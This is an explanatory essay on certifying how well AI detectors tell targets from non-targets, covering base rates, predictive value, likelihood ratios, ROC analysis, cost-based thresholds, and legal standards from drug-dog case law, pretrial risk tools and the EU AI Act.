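# Certifying that an AI system can tell targets from non-targets, given base rates and error costs

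## What a certificate of discrimination claims

Many AI systems have one job, deciding whether a case belongs to a particular kind. They pick out diseased eyes in photographs, wanted faces in a crowd, bombs in luggage and, in some weapons, combatants among civilians. Engineers call this ability discrimination, in the sense of telling things apart, not unfair treatment. Certification means that someone with authority, such as a regulator or a test laboratory, examines a system and vouches that it discriminates well enough for a stated use.

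Two facts make this harder than it sounds. What a system looks for may be common in one place and rare in the next, and letting one case slip by seldom costs the same as raising a false alarm. An invented example brings out the trouble with rarity. Suppose a system flags 90% of the cases it ought to flag and 1% of the cases it ought to leave alone, and three customers install identical copies. At site A one case in five is of the kind the system looks for. At site B it is one in a hundred, and at site C one in ten thousand. After 100,000 cases at each site, the counts come out like this:

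| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Non-targets | 80,000 | 99,000 | 99,990 |
| Targets flagged | 18,000 | 900 | 9 |
| Targets missed | 2,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Non-targets flagged | 800 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 48% | 0.9% |

The machine is the same at all three sites. A guard at site A can act on a flag with some confidence. At site B a flag is right about half the time, and at site C the guard will check more than a hundred false alarms for every real target.

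A target is a case the system is meant to detect, and every other case is a non-target. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases at a given site that are targets (20%, 1% and 0.01% in the table). Sensitivity is the share of targets that the system flags (90%), and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags (1%). Some fields instead use specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The bottom row of the table shows the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are targets. PPV is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is a share of all targets, not of flagged cases.

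Even experts confuse a test's sensitivity with the probability that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast cancer screening as an example. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have cancer, yet physicians asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead. Psychologists call this base rate neglect. A certificate that quoted only "90% detection" would encourage this mistake.

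### Bayes' rule in odds

A single multiplication links the three columns. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it isn't, so a base rate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Among the flagged cases, the number of targets is the base rate times the sensitivity (times the number of cases), and the number of non-targets is one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. Divide the one by the other and the result is Bayes' rule in odds form:

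odds after a flag = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a case is a target. For the example system it is 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90. At site A, 0.25 × 90 gives odds of 22.5 to 1, a PPV of 96%. At site B, multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 90 gives slightly less than even odds. At site C, where the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, the result is less than 1 to 100.

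The rule can also be solved for the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given PPV. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does this for the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. At a base rate of 1%, a flag that is right half the time needs a likelihood ratio of 99, so the example system falls just short at site B. At site C it would need 9,999, which at the same sensitivity means about nine false alarms in 100,000 cases instead of a thousand. Real tools can be far weaker than the example system. From public records for one Florida county, Pollanen estimates a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for the "high risk" flag of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In that county's data, where 17.3% of defendants went on to violent reoffending, 47% of the flags were right. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 3%, about 12%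 would be right. How high a PPV the law requires before anyone may act on a flag is a separate question.

This arithmetic assumes that the 90% and the 1% hold at every site, so that only the frequency of targets changes while targets and non-targets each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) considers it a reasonable assumption in many medical settings, where diseases cause their signs and populations differ in how many people have the disease. In other settings the assumption can be badly wrong, and then the certified rates no longer hold.

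### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors give each case a score, and a person or software flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Targets score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Metz (1979) notes in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* that a medical test without such overlap would be perfect. Because of the overlap, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses some targets, and lowering it does the reverse. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The threshold in use corresponds to one point on the curve, called the operating point. For the example system, that point is 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

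Signal detection theory is the standard model of the overlap. It came out of work on radar. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall, of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors in the 1950s, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the experimental study of how people sense faint sights and sounds. A listener deciding whether there was a tone in the noise faces the same problem as a radar operator deciding whether a blip is a plane.

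In its simplest form, the theory represents scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for non-targets and, further to the right, one for targets. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and the position of the threshold is the criterion. Both can be calculated from a single operating point. Let z(p) be the position, in standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, of the point with a proportion p of the curve to its left. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives d′ as z(sensitivity) minus z(false positive rate), and the criterion, measured from the centre of the non-targets, as z(specificity). For the example system, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6, and the criterion is 2.33 standard deviations above the average non-target.

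So d′ measures how well the system separates the two groups, while the criterion measures how readily it flags. Slide the criterion and hold d′ at 3.6, and the same machine behaves like this:

| Setting | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV at A | PPV at B | PPV at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 97.5% | 5% | 20 | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| As installed | 90% | 1% | 90 | 96% | 48% | 0.9% |
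| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 99% | 88% | 6.5% |

The best row depends on the base rate and the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms people would judge as bad as one miss. The lenient and strict rows are extrapolations that assume two bell curves of equal width, and Wixted (2026) notes in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* that curves measured in practice often depart from that pattern. A laboratory that has tested the system only as installed has good evidence for the middle row but is guessing at the other two.

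Rescaling the scores does not move the curve if the cases stay in the same order. Pollanen proves that such a transformation leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged. A vendor may respond to complaints about false alarms by recalibrating, which means adjusting the scores until they match observed frequencies. This may make the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it does not make the system better at telling targets from non-targets.

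### Why accuracy will not do

A buyer who wants one number will probably ask for accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. Accuracy equals the sensitivity times the base rate, plus the specificity times the share of non-targets, so it varies by site. For the example system it is 97.2% at site A, 98.9% at site B and 99.0% at site C, rising even though a growing share of the flags are false alarms. A system that never flags anything would be more accurate than the example system at both site B (99.0%) and site C (99.99%). Metz made the same point with a physician who always declares a disease absent and is right 95% of the time when 5% of patients have it.

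Accuracy can also mislead when two tests are compared on the same population. Metz imagines two tests given to the same 1,200 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The more sensitive test misses 60 of the ill patients and gives false alarms for 100 of the healthy ones. The other misses 120 and gives 40 false alarms. Each makes 160 mistakes, so each is 87% accurate, but nobody would be indifferent between them if the disease were dangerous but curable. Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, whatever their consequences for the patient.

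Percent correct also mixes the threshold with the ability to discriminate. Wixted compares two people in a memory test where half the faces are ones they have seen and half are new. The first classifies 84% of each kind correctly. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, and so scores 74%. Under the equal-width model, both have a d′ of 2.0. The second person is just more willing to say yes, and different instructions might close the gap in scores.

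### Why the area under the curve will not do

Researchers who know the problems with accuracy usually turn to the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Landy proves that, for a system that scores cases, the AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation. The example system's AUC is about 0.995 on the bell-curve model, and it would be the same at all three sites because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate.

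That makes it a good answer to a developer's question. Wixted recommends the area for applied work because it does not depend on the scores following bell curves, and a team choosing between two designs has reason to want a measure that ignores where anyone will later put the threshold. A certifier needs to know what will happen at one threshold, in one sort of place. All three rows of the table of settings have the same AUC, and at site B their PPVs run from 16% to 88%. Pollanen gives a cruder illustration with a model whose AUC is 0.70: roughly 70% of its flags are right where half the cases are targets, 25% where a tenth are, and 10% where 3% are. These are approximations, and have to be, because an AUC fixes no PPV until someone names a threshold. (The likelihood ratios they imply drift from about 2.3 to 3.6.)

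Flores and colleagues show that when a system's scores are calibrated probabilities, its AUC is proportional to its accuracy averaged over a range of base rates. The system's own scores, rather than a doctor or regulator, determine that range, so the AUCs of two rival systems average accuracy over different base rates. The AUC also ignores whether the scores are calibrated. In a public sample of intensive-care records, Flores and colleagues found that a standard score for predicting death in hospital had a better AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its probabilities were badly off for African American patients and nearly right for Caucasian patients. They concede that the sample was too small to support a general conclusion. Still, a single cut-off on such a score would stand for different risks in the two groups, and the AUC would not reveal this.

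### The parts of a certificate

The quantity left to certify is the pair of error rates at the threshold in use. PPV is what the person holding the flag cares about, but it belongs to the machine and the site jointly, and a certificate promising 96% on the strength of a trial at site A would be wildly wrong at site C. With the pair in hand, each site can work out its own PPV from its own base rate. Suppose for a moment that the example system reads photographs of eyes. A certificate for it might run as follows:

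> Version 4.2 flags every photograph that scores 0.87 or more. At that threshold, it misses at most 12% of targets and flags at most 1.2% of non-targets, with 95% confidence in each limit. A target is an eye that a panel of three specialists grades as needing treatment. The limits apply to adults with diabetes whom clinic staff photograph with the approved camera. The certificate lapses if the software, the threshold or the camera changes, or if either error rate is above its limit in a yearly check.

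The certifier names a version because a retrained model is a new system, whose scores may mean something different even if the threshold stays the same. The certifier also names a threshold because the certificate would otherwise cover every row of the table of settings.

The rates in a certificate depend on how it defines a target. Metz warns that sensitivity and specificity mean nothing until the disease state is explicit, and gives the example of a study that may count patients with any tumour as positive, or only those with malignant ones. The same images will yield different rates under each definition. The definition also has to include the reference standard, which is the method that decides what each test case really is. In the sample certificate, the reference standard is the panel, so any errors it makes will affect the measured rates.

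Stating the population matters because an error rate is an average over many kinds of cases. The same software could have a false positive rate of 1% among young patients with healthy eyes and 5% among older patients with cataracts, even if the target disease is equally common in both groups.

The error limits are looser than the rates the system achieved, since a system can do well on a finite test partly by chance. At the limits, the likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.012, or about 73, and the PPV that site B can count on drops from 48% to 43%. There are two limits because misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, and under a single combined limit a system could offset a high rate of one with a low rate of the other. The 95% confidence describes the test. A system whose true error rate exceeds a limit would have at most one chance in twenty of passing on that limit.

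The certificate's last part gives the conditions for withdrawing it. Some are events anyone can see, such as a software update or a new camera. Others require someone to keep checking flagged and unflagged cases against the reference standard after the system is in use. Checking the unflagged cases takes the most work, because at site C the single missed target is among about 99,000 cases the system did not flag.

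## Turning a legal standard into an error limit

The sample certificate for eye photographs allowed 12% misses and 1.2% false alarms. The law behind a certificate rarely supplies such figures, so somebody has to choose them. American police, for example, may search a car if they have "probable cause", and European law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Some police rules on face recognition do cap false alarms, but humanitarian law sets no error rate for the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Drafters have to decide what to limit before they can decide how strict the limit should be.

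### Five readings of a standard

A rule that a detector must be "reliable" could be read in five ways. It could set a minimum PPV, so that flags are correct often enough to justify whatever happens next. This protects the people the system flags. A maximum false positive rate protects a larger group, all the non-targets the system screens. Someone worried about bombs would want a minimum sensitivity instead, while a manager might prefer a limit on total errors, counting both misses and false alarms. The fifth reading requires only that the system do as well as the people who did the job before. This seems modest, and it seems to spare the drafter from choosing a number.

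Here is the example system under one version of each. The human screener in the last row is also invented. It catches 80% of targets and flags 0.5% of non-targets.

| Requirement | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of flags right | 96%, pass | 48%, fail | 0.9%, fail |
| At most 2% of non-targets flagged | 1%, pass | 1%, pass | 1%, pass |
| At least 85% of targets flagged | 90%, pass | 90%, pass | 90%, pass |
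| At most 3,000 errors in 100,000 cases | 2,800, pass | 1,090, pass | 1,001, pass |
| Fewer errors than the human screener | 2,800 against 4,400, pass | 1,090 against 695, fail | 1,001 against 502, fail |

The system passes all five tests at site A but only three at sites B and C, so a drafter who considered only site A could mistake the choice of test for a matter of wording. The cap on total errors gives the oddest results. If it is tightened from 3,000 to 2,000, the system fails it only at site A, the one site where its flags are nearly always right. A system that never flagged anything would easily meet the cap at the other two, with 1,000 errors at site B and 10 at site C.

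Comparing the machine with a human still requires a choice of measure. At every site the machine catches more targets than the screener but raises twice as many false alarms, so which is better depends on how the drafter weighs the two kinds of error. The table adds them together, so the base rate determines which has the lower total. "As good as a human" is one of the other four readings with the human's score as the limit, and a drafter should say which one.

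The two rate limits give the same verdict at every site, provided that targets look the same from site to site and so do non-targets. A laboratory can therefore test a system against them without knowing where a customer will install it. But the limits don't account for the number of cases a site handles. If site C handled ten million cases a year, the system would meet its 2% cap and still send guards after 100,000 false alarms to find 900 targets.

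### What a PPV floor demands

A PPV floor is the reading closest to how lawyers talk about suspicion, and a laboratory can't test it directly. It can test the likelihood ratio, though, and Bayes' rule in odds form converts one into the other. Call the PPV the law demands α and the base rate π. A PPV of α means odds of α to 1 − α after a flag. The odds before it were π to 1 − π. The likelihood ratio has to carry the case from the earlier odds to the later ones, so

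likelihood ratio needed = α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π

The first factor, set by the law, is 1 for a PPV of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The second, set by the site, is 4 at site A, 99 at site B and 9,999 at site C. Moving from site B to site C therefore makes the requirement about a hundred times stricter, while raising the legal standard from "more likely than not" to 90% makes it nine times stricter.

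The error limit is the sensitivity divided by the ratio. Suppose the drafter keeps the certificate's 88% floor on sensitivity and wants half the flags to be right. At site B the false positive rate can then be at most 0.89%, so the certificate's 1.2% is too loose. At site C it can be at most 0.009%. At site A it can be as high as 22% because targets are so common there. A system could flag 17,600 of the 80,000 non-targets and still be right half the time, because it would also flag 17,600 targets.

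So a PPV floor is demanding where targets are rare and lax where they are common. If the base rate is above the floor, the required ratio drops below 1 and a system that flags people at random will pass. The floor also doesn't limit misses. In the strict setting from the table of thresholds, the example system reaches a PPV of 88% at site B but misses 30% of targets. Anyone who adopts a PPV floor also needs the other two limits.

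### Predicting violence before trial

Pollanen studied pretrial risk tools, which work at low base rates. In most jurisdictions police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial, and in New York City often fewer than 2%. For a flag to be right half the time, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 49 at a 2% base rate, 32 at 3%, and 19 at 5%. Pollanen puts the ratio of the tools in use at roughly 2 to 6.

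The estimate of 2 to 6 is based on one direct measurement, the 4.3 for COMPAS in Florida, and on published AUCs. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a statewide study of the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted of the modern tools, found 0.64 to 0.66. An AUC doesn't determine a likelihood ratio until someone picks a threshold, and a stricter threshold would raise the ratio but catch fewer of the people who would go on to violence. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUC of 0.68 reaches a ratio of 32 only at a threshold so high that it catches about one in a million of those people.

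Recalibrating the scores will not help either, because it does not change the likelihood ratio at each threshold. If the new scale merges neighbouring scores, some thresholds disappear. Raising the ratio would require information that separates violent people from peaceful ones better than criminal records do.

The base rates describe only the defendants whom judges chose to release. If the detained defendants were more dangerous, the true rate would be higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen tests this objection by doubling the rate from 3% to 6%. The required ratio is then still about 16, which reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

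A cap on the average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Pollanen models two groups who commit violence equally often, but police watch one more closely, so its peaceful members pick up more recorded "risk factors". In a worked example with ten such factors, the same threshold catches 62.4% of the violent people in each group, but falsely flags 1.1% of the peaceful people in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the other. With a base rate of 3% in both groups, 64% of flags are correct in the first and 11% in the second. The model is deliberately simple. In the Florida data, the false positive rate was 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants, which fits the model but does not prove that policing caused the difference.

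Pollanen borrows the 50% benchmark from the civil standard of proof and states that detention law sets no such number. The federal Bail Reform Act requires "clear and convincing evidence" that no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of others. In a 1982 survey, federal judges put that phrase at about 75% on average. This doesn't justify a PPV floor of 75%, because the figure measures how sure a judge must be of a finding, and the finding may itself be about a risk. A judge can be quite certain that a defendant has a one-in-ten chance of committing violence. According to the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, existing doctrine has not settled whether that chance is high enough to detain someone. A judge can at least calculate how often a flag is right. At a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, it is right one time in nine, so courts would detain nine flagged people to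 prevent one violent offence. Pollanen wants risk reports to state this.

### A drug dog before the Supreme Court

American courts have argued about this choice most openly in cases about drug-sniffing dogs. In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris for an expired licence plate. Harris refused a search, so Wheetley walked his German shepherd, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

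Harris argued that the alert had not given Wheetley probable cause, which American law describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The Florida Supreme Court agreed and held that the state must always produce the dog's training and certification records with an explanation of what they mean, its field record (including alerts that turned up nothing), and evidence of the handler's experience. Under this rule, an officer who kept no full field record could never have probable cause based on the dog's alert.

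The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rejected any fixed checklist, because probable cause depends on all the circumstances. It also rejected treating field records as the best evidence. When a dog misses drugs, nobody searches the car, so the miss is never recorded. When a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the examiners know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a court may therefore presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. The defendant may argue that the standards were lax, that the methods were faulty, or that the handler cued the dog.

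The controlled test measures sensitivity and the false positive rate, and the field record measures something close to the PPV. The Florida judges were right to want the PPV, because "fair probability that a search will find something" is a statement about flagged cars. On that reading, one of Kagan's two complaints no longer applies, since missed drugs don't affect how often an alert is right.

Her other complaint is stronger and concerns what counts as a target. A dog that alerts to the smell of marijuana removed yesterday has done its job, but the officer is looking for marijuana that is still there. Kagan answers that an alert normally makes it fairly probable that drugs or evidence will turn up anyway. That is a claim about PPV, and the opinion gives no figure for it.

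The *Brief of Amici Curiae*, an outside argument that the American Civil Liberties Union and associations of defence lawyers submitted to the court, collected several figures on how often drug dogs' alerts were right. In New South Wales, an independent agency followed more than 10,000 alerts over two years, and searches found drugs after 26% of them. The best dog was right 56% of the time and the worst 7%, though all were of one breed and had the same training and certification. In several suburban police departments near Chicago, searches found drugs after 44% of alerts, and after 27% when the driver was Hispanic. At a set of Florida roadblocks, police stopped about 1,330 cars and searched a car only if two dogs alerted. They searched 28 and made one arrest for drugs.

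The brief calls that last result a 96% rate of false alerts, which is correct as a share of alerts. But 27 mistaken alerts among some 1,330 cars is a false positive rate of about 2%, even if every fruitless alert counts as an error. Suppose the two dogs together would have caught 90% of the cars carrying drugs. Their likelihood ratio would then be about 45, and an alert on a driver whom police already gave a one-in-four chance of carrying drugs would be right about 94% of the time. The same alert was nearly useless at a roadblock because hardly anyone there had drugs. So a presumption about a dog can't hold everywhere the handler takes it, and a field record from roadblocks would be just as misleading about a stop like Harris's.

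The brief more seriously undermines the claim that controlled tests are clean. It describes an experiment at the University of California, Davis, in which 18 certified teams of dog and handler searched four rooms, twice each. The rooms contained no drugs or explosives, but the researchers told the handlers that there might be some, and that markers showed some of the locations. The teams reported 225 alerts, more of them at the markers than elsewhere, and only one team made no false alert. The handler's expectations could also have influenced Aldo's weekly practice, since Wheetley hid the drugs himself and then led the dog to look. His logs recorded that Aldo always found them, which is evidence of sensitivity, and otherwise graded him "satisfactorily", the higher of two marks. Nobody reported a false positive rate. Aldo's one formal certificate had also expired, but the Supreme Court answered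 that his training had continued. It declined to consider doubts about the training and testing themselves, because Harris's lawyer had not raised them at trial.

The Florida rule shut out every dog new to the job. It also relied on the police to keep honest records, and Wheetley had recorded only the alerts that ended in arrests, a practice that would make any dog look perfect.

### A number for probable cause

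While the case was pending, Goldberg (2013), in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, proposed that courts require a minimum probability, just under 50%, when suspicion comes from a dog, a fingerprint match or a face recognition system. The errors of these sources can be counted, so courts could compare their measured reliability with a fixed figure. She wrote that a percentage would be false precision when an officer relies on experience, as in judging a nervous driver. She chose a figure near 50% because judges already know what "slightly more likely than not" feels like, and she thought they could recognise a probability slightly below that.

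Goldberg imagines a drug-sniffing dog, Bandit, with a false positive rate of 0.2%, in a place where one car in 10,000 contains cocaine. Even if he never misses, only about one in 21 of his alerts is correct. She therefore prefers field records, which already reflect the local base rate, the officer's earlier suspicion and the handler's cueing, and would count every fruitless search as an error. One of her cases shows a court relying on the wrong count. A dog called Dusty had sniffed 89 times and alerted 57 times, and searches found nothing after 25 of those alerts. An investigator divided the 25 errors by all 89 sniffs and testified that Dusty was wrong almost 30% of the time, and the appeal judges reasoned from 70% accuracy. Counting only the 57 alerts gives an accuracy of 56%.

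The Supreme Court has long said that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". The law professor Orin Kerr defends that position with an imaginary study finding marijuana in 60% of Harvard's dormitory rooms. He argues that a judge asked for a warrant to search one of those rooms would rightly hesitate, wondering why the police had learned nothing about that particular room, but that a fixed percentage would push the judge to sign anyway. Goldberg replies that the study is about a group of rooms, whereas a dog's alert is about one car.

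Goldberg's reply is not quite right, because a dog's PPV is also a group figure, the share of cars with drugs among those where the dog alerted. The two cases differ in their likelihood ratios. The Harvard study has a ratio of 1 for any given room, since it gives the same figure for a room with drugs as for one without. Under a rule that required a minimum ratio above 1 as well as a minimum PPV, a judge would refuse Kerr's warrant but might allow a search based on an alert from Goldberg's dog. She concedes a harder point, that a judge who privately doubts how the police gathered a 49% figure may feel bound to accept it if the threshold is 45%.

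The 1982 survey also asked federal judges what probability probable cause requires. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps 2014) reports that the 166 answers averaged 44.52%, with at least two judges at 10% and one at 90%. The example system has a likelihood ratio of 90. At site A, even the 90% judge needs a ratio of only 36, so every judge would accept a flag. At site C, the 10% judges need 1,111, so no judge would. At site B, the required ratio ranges from 11 to 891. A judge at the average needs about 79 and would accept the flag, but not if the lawyers relied on the certified limits, which guarantee a ratio of only 73. The vagueness of the law can therefore change the outcome at middling base rates but hardly matters at the extremes.

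Some would let the number vary with the stakes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he would try hard to uphold a roadblock that searched every car for a kidnapped child, but not one meant to catch a bootlegger. The Court has also approved a drink-driving checkpoint that stopped 126 cars and caught two drunk drivers, or about 1.6%, because a brief stop intrudes less than a search and doesn't need probable cause. Goldberg accepts that courts may require less for a lighter intrusion, but resists a sliding scale based on the gravity of the crime, arguing that judges would set it already knowing what the police had found.

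Phipps's criticism of *Harris* is more practical. A defendant may argue that a certifier's standards are too lax, but the Court never defined "lax", so judges will tend to accept any certificate. Phipps wants a uniform minimum standard for certifying dogs, which seems a better remedy than a universal number and requires less of judges. The Court was right that only a controlled test can show how a detector performs on cases whose truth is known. It should have required blind tests and published error rates, and then asked how common drugs were among the cars the dog usually sniffs.

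### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing and medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Companies that put them on the market must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The article does not specify a figure or a metric.

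Recital 74, in the copy kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state-of-the-art standard is the same as the fifth reading, except that the comparison is with rival machines instead of the human screener. It is a poor guide where every machine is weak. A violence predictor with a likelihood ratio of 6 would match the best of Pollanen's range even though most of its flags were wrong, so it could be rejected only on the basis of its intended purpose. The duty to perform consistently fits the two error rates better than it fits PPV, because no provider can keep PPV steady from one customer to the next.

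The duty to declare a metric is useful, but it leaves the choice of metric to the provider. The maker of the example system could truthfully declare 99% accuracy for site B, and so could the maker of a system that never flags anything. Under the recital, the information should be clear and free of misleading statements, but a buyer would still be wise to insist on both error rates at the threshold in use.

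Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and if a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Like the presumption in *Harris*, this one is only as reliable as the test behind it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

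The accuracy standard is still in preparation. Planners at first combined it with robustness in one document. The entry for the separate accuracy part, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of that project. A summary in *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks standards, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Because the standard has to serve both eye clinics and border posts, it can hardly contain a false positive limit. At best it will explain how providers should choose a metric and measure it.

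The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules, giving the late standards as one reason. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. If the accuracy standard is late again, providers will have to defend their own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy, in whatever metric they have chosen to declare.

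## Choosing the threshold from error costs

A provider that has to defend its own reading of "appropriate" accuracy can argue that it set the threshold where errors do the least harm. Someone must first say how bad each kind of error is, and the provider can then calculate the threshold.

### The rule for a single case

Suppose a case has probability p of being a target. If the guard flags it, there is a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, and if the guard lets it pass, there is a p chance of a miss. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M. On average flagging then costs (1 − p)F and letting the case pass costs pM, so flagging is cheaper when

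p > F ÷ (F + M)

If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the cut-off is a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being a target. A guard who accepts that ratio should stop a traveller who is 97% likely to be harmless, because the remaining 3% is above the cut-off. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

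F is how much worse it is to flag a non-target than to leave it alone, and M is how much worse it is to miss a target than to catch it. In Elkan's bank example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a thief is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%, but a $20 payment only once it passes 34%. So a single cost ratio for a whole site works only if the cases there have roughly similar stakes.

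### From one case to a whole site

Bayes' rule in odds form also works for a single score. Write L(x) for how many times more common the exact score x is among targets than among non-targets. A case with that score has odds of π/(1 − π) × L(x) of being a target, where π is the base rate. Flagging pays when those odds exceed F/M, so the rule becomes

flag when L(x) > (1 − π)/π × F/M

L(x) applies to a single score, whereas the likelihood ratio of 90 in the earlier sections is an average over all flagged cases, most of which score well above the threshold. At the installed threshold, L(x) is only about 6.6.

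If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, L(x) equals e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2, where x is the distance from the centre of the non-targets in standard deviations. Taking logarithms gives the best place for the criterion:

best criterion = d′/2 + ln[(1 − π)/π × F/M] ÷ d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves, which is the right criterion when targets and non-targets are equally common and both errors are equally bad. The second term moves the criterion up when targets are rare and down when misses are worse than false alarms. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) give the same formula, measured from the midpoint, in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. They stress that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal, so one that maximises accuracy will generally be wrong for someone who cares more about misses.

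For the example system d′ is 3.6. At site B, with one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, the quantity in square brackets is 99 ÷ 50, or 1.98. Its logarithm is 0.68, which divided by 3.6 gives 0.19, so the criterion belongs at 1.80 + 0.19 = 1.99. Here are the results for all three sites, with costs counted in false alarms per 100,000 cases:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(x) needed to flag | 0.08 | 1.98 | 200 |
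| Best sensitivity | 99.4% | 94.7% | 63% |
| Best false positive rate | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 29% | 11% |
| Cost at the best threshold | 16,900 | 4,950 | 240 |
| Cost as installed | 100,800 | 5,990 | 1,050 |
| Cost of flagging everything | 80,000 | 99,000 | 99,990 |
| Cost of flagging nothing | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 500 |

The installed threshold is nearly right for site B but bad for the other two. At site A it costs more than flagging everybody, because it misses 2,000 targets. At site C it costs twice as much as switching the machine off. Its total cost across the three sites is about 107,800, against 22,100 with a separate threshold for each site. The best single threshold has 98.5% sensitivity and a 7.5% false positive rate, and costs about 36,700. Most of the extra cost falls on sites B and C, and site C would get about 7,500 false alarms to find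 its ten targets.

The table assumes that scores follow the bell curves. Site C's column is the most sensitive to this assumption because it depends on the highest-scoring 0.05% of non-targets, and a test with a few thousand non-targets would include only one or two of those.

The threshold chosen from a cost ratio can also have a PPV below a legal minimum. At site B, only 29% of flags are correct at the threshold that minimizes error costs, so a court that required half of them to be correct would reject it. The loosest threshold that meets the court's requirement would minimize error costs only for someone who considered a miss about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

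### Capping one error

Legislators may be unwilling to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Under the Neyman-Pearson approach, they instead cap one kind of error, and the engineer makes the other as small as the cap allows. According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare targets, this avoids two drawbacks of the cost-based approach, which requires known costs and doesn't explicitly control either error by itself.

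If false positives are capped at 2%, the engineer sets the criterion at 2.05, the value that 2% of non-targets exceed, and the example system then detects 94% of targets. This calculation uses neither a base rate nor a cost ratio, so it is well suited to a statute.

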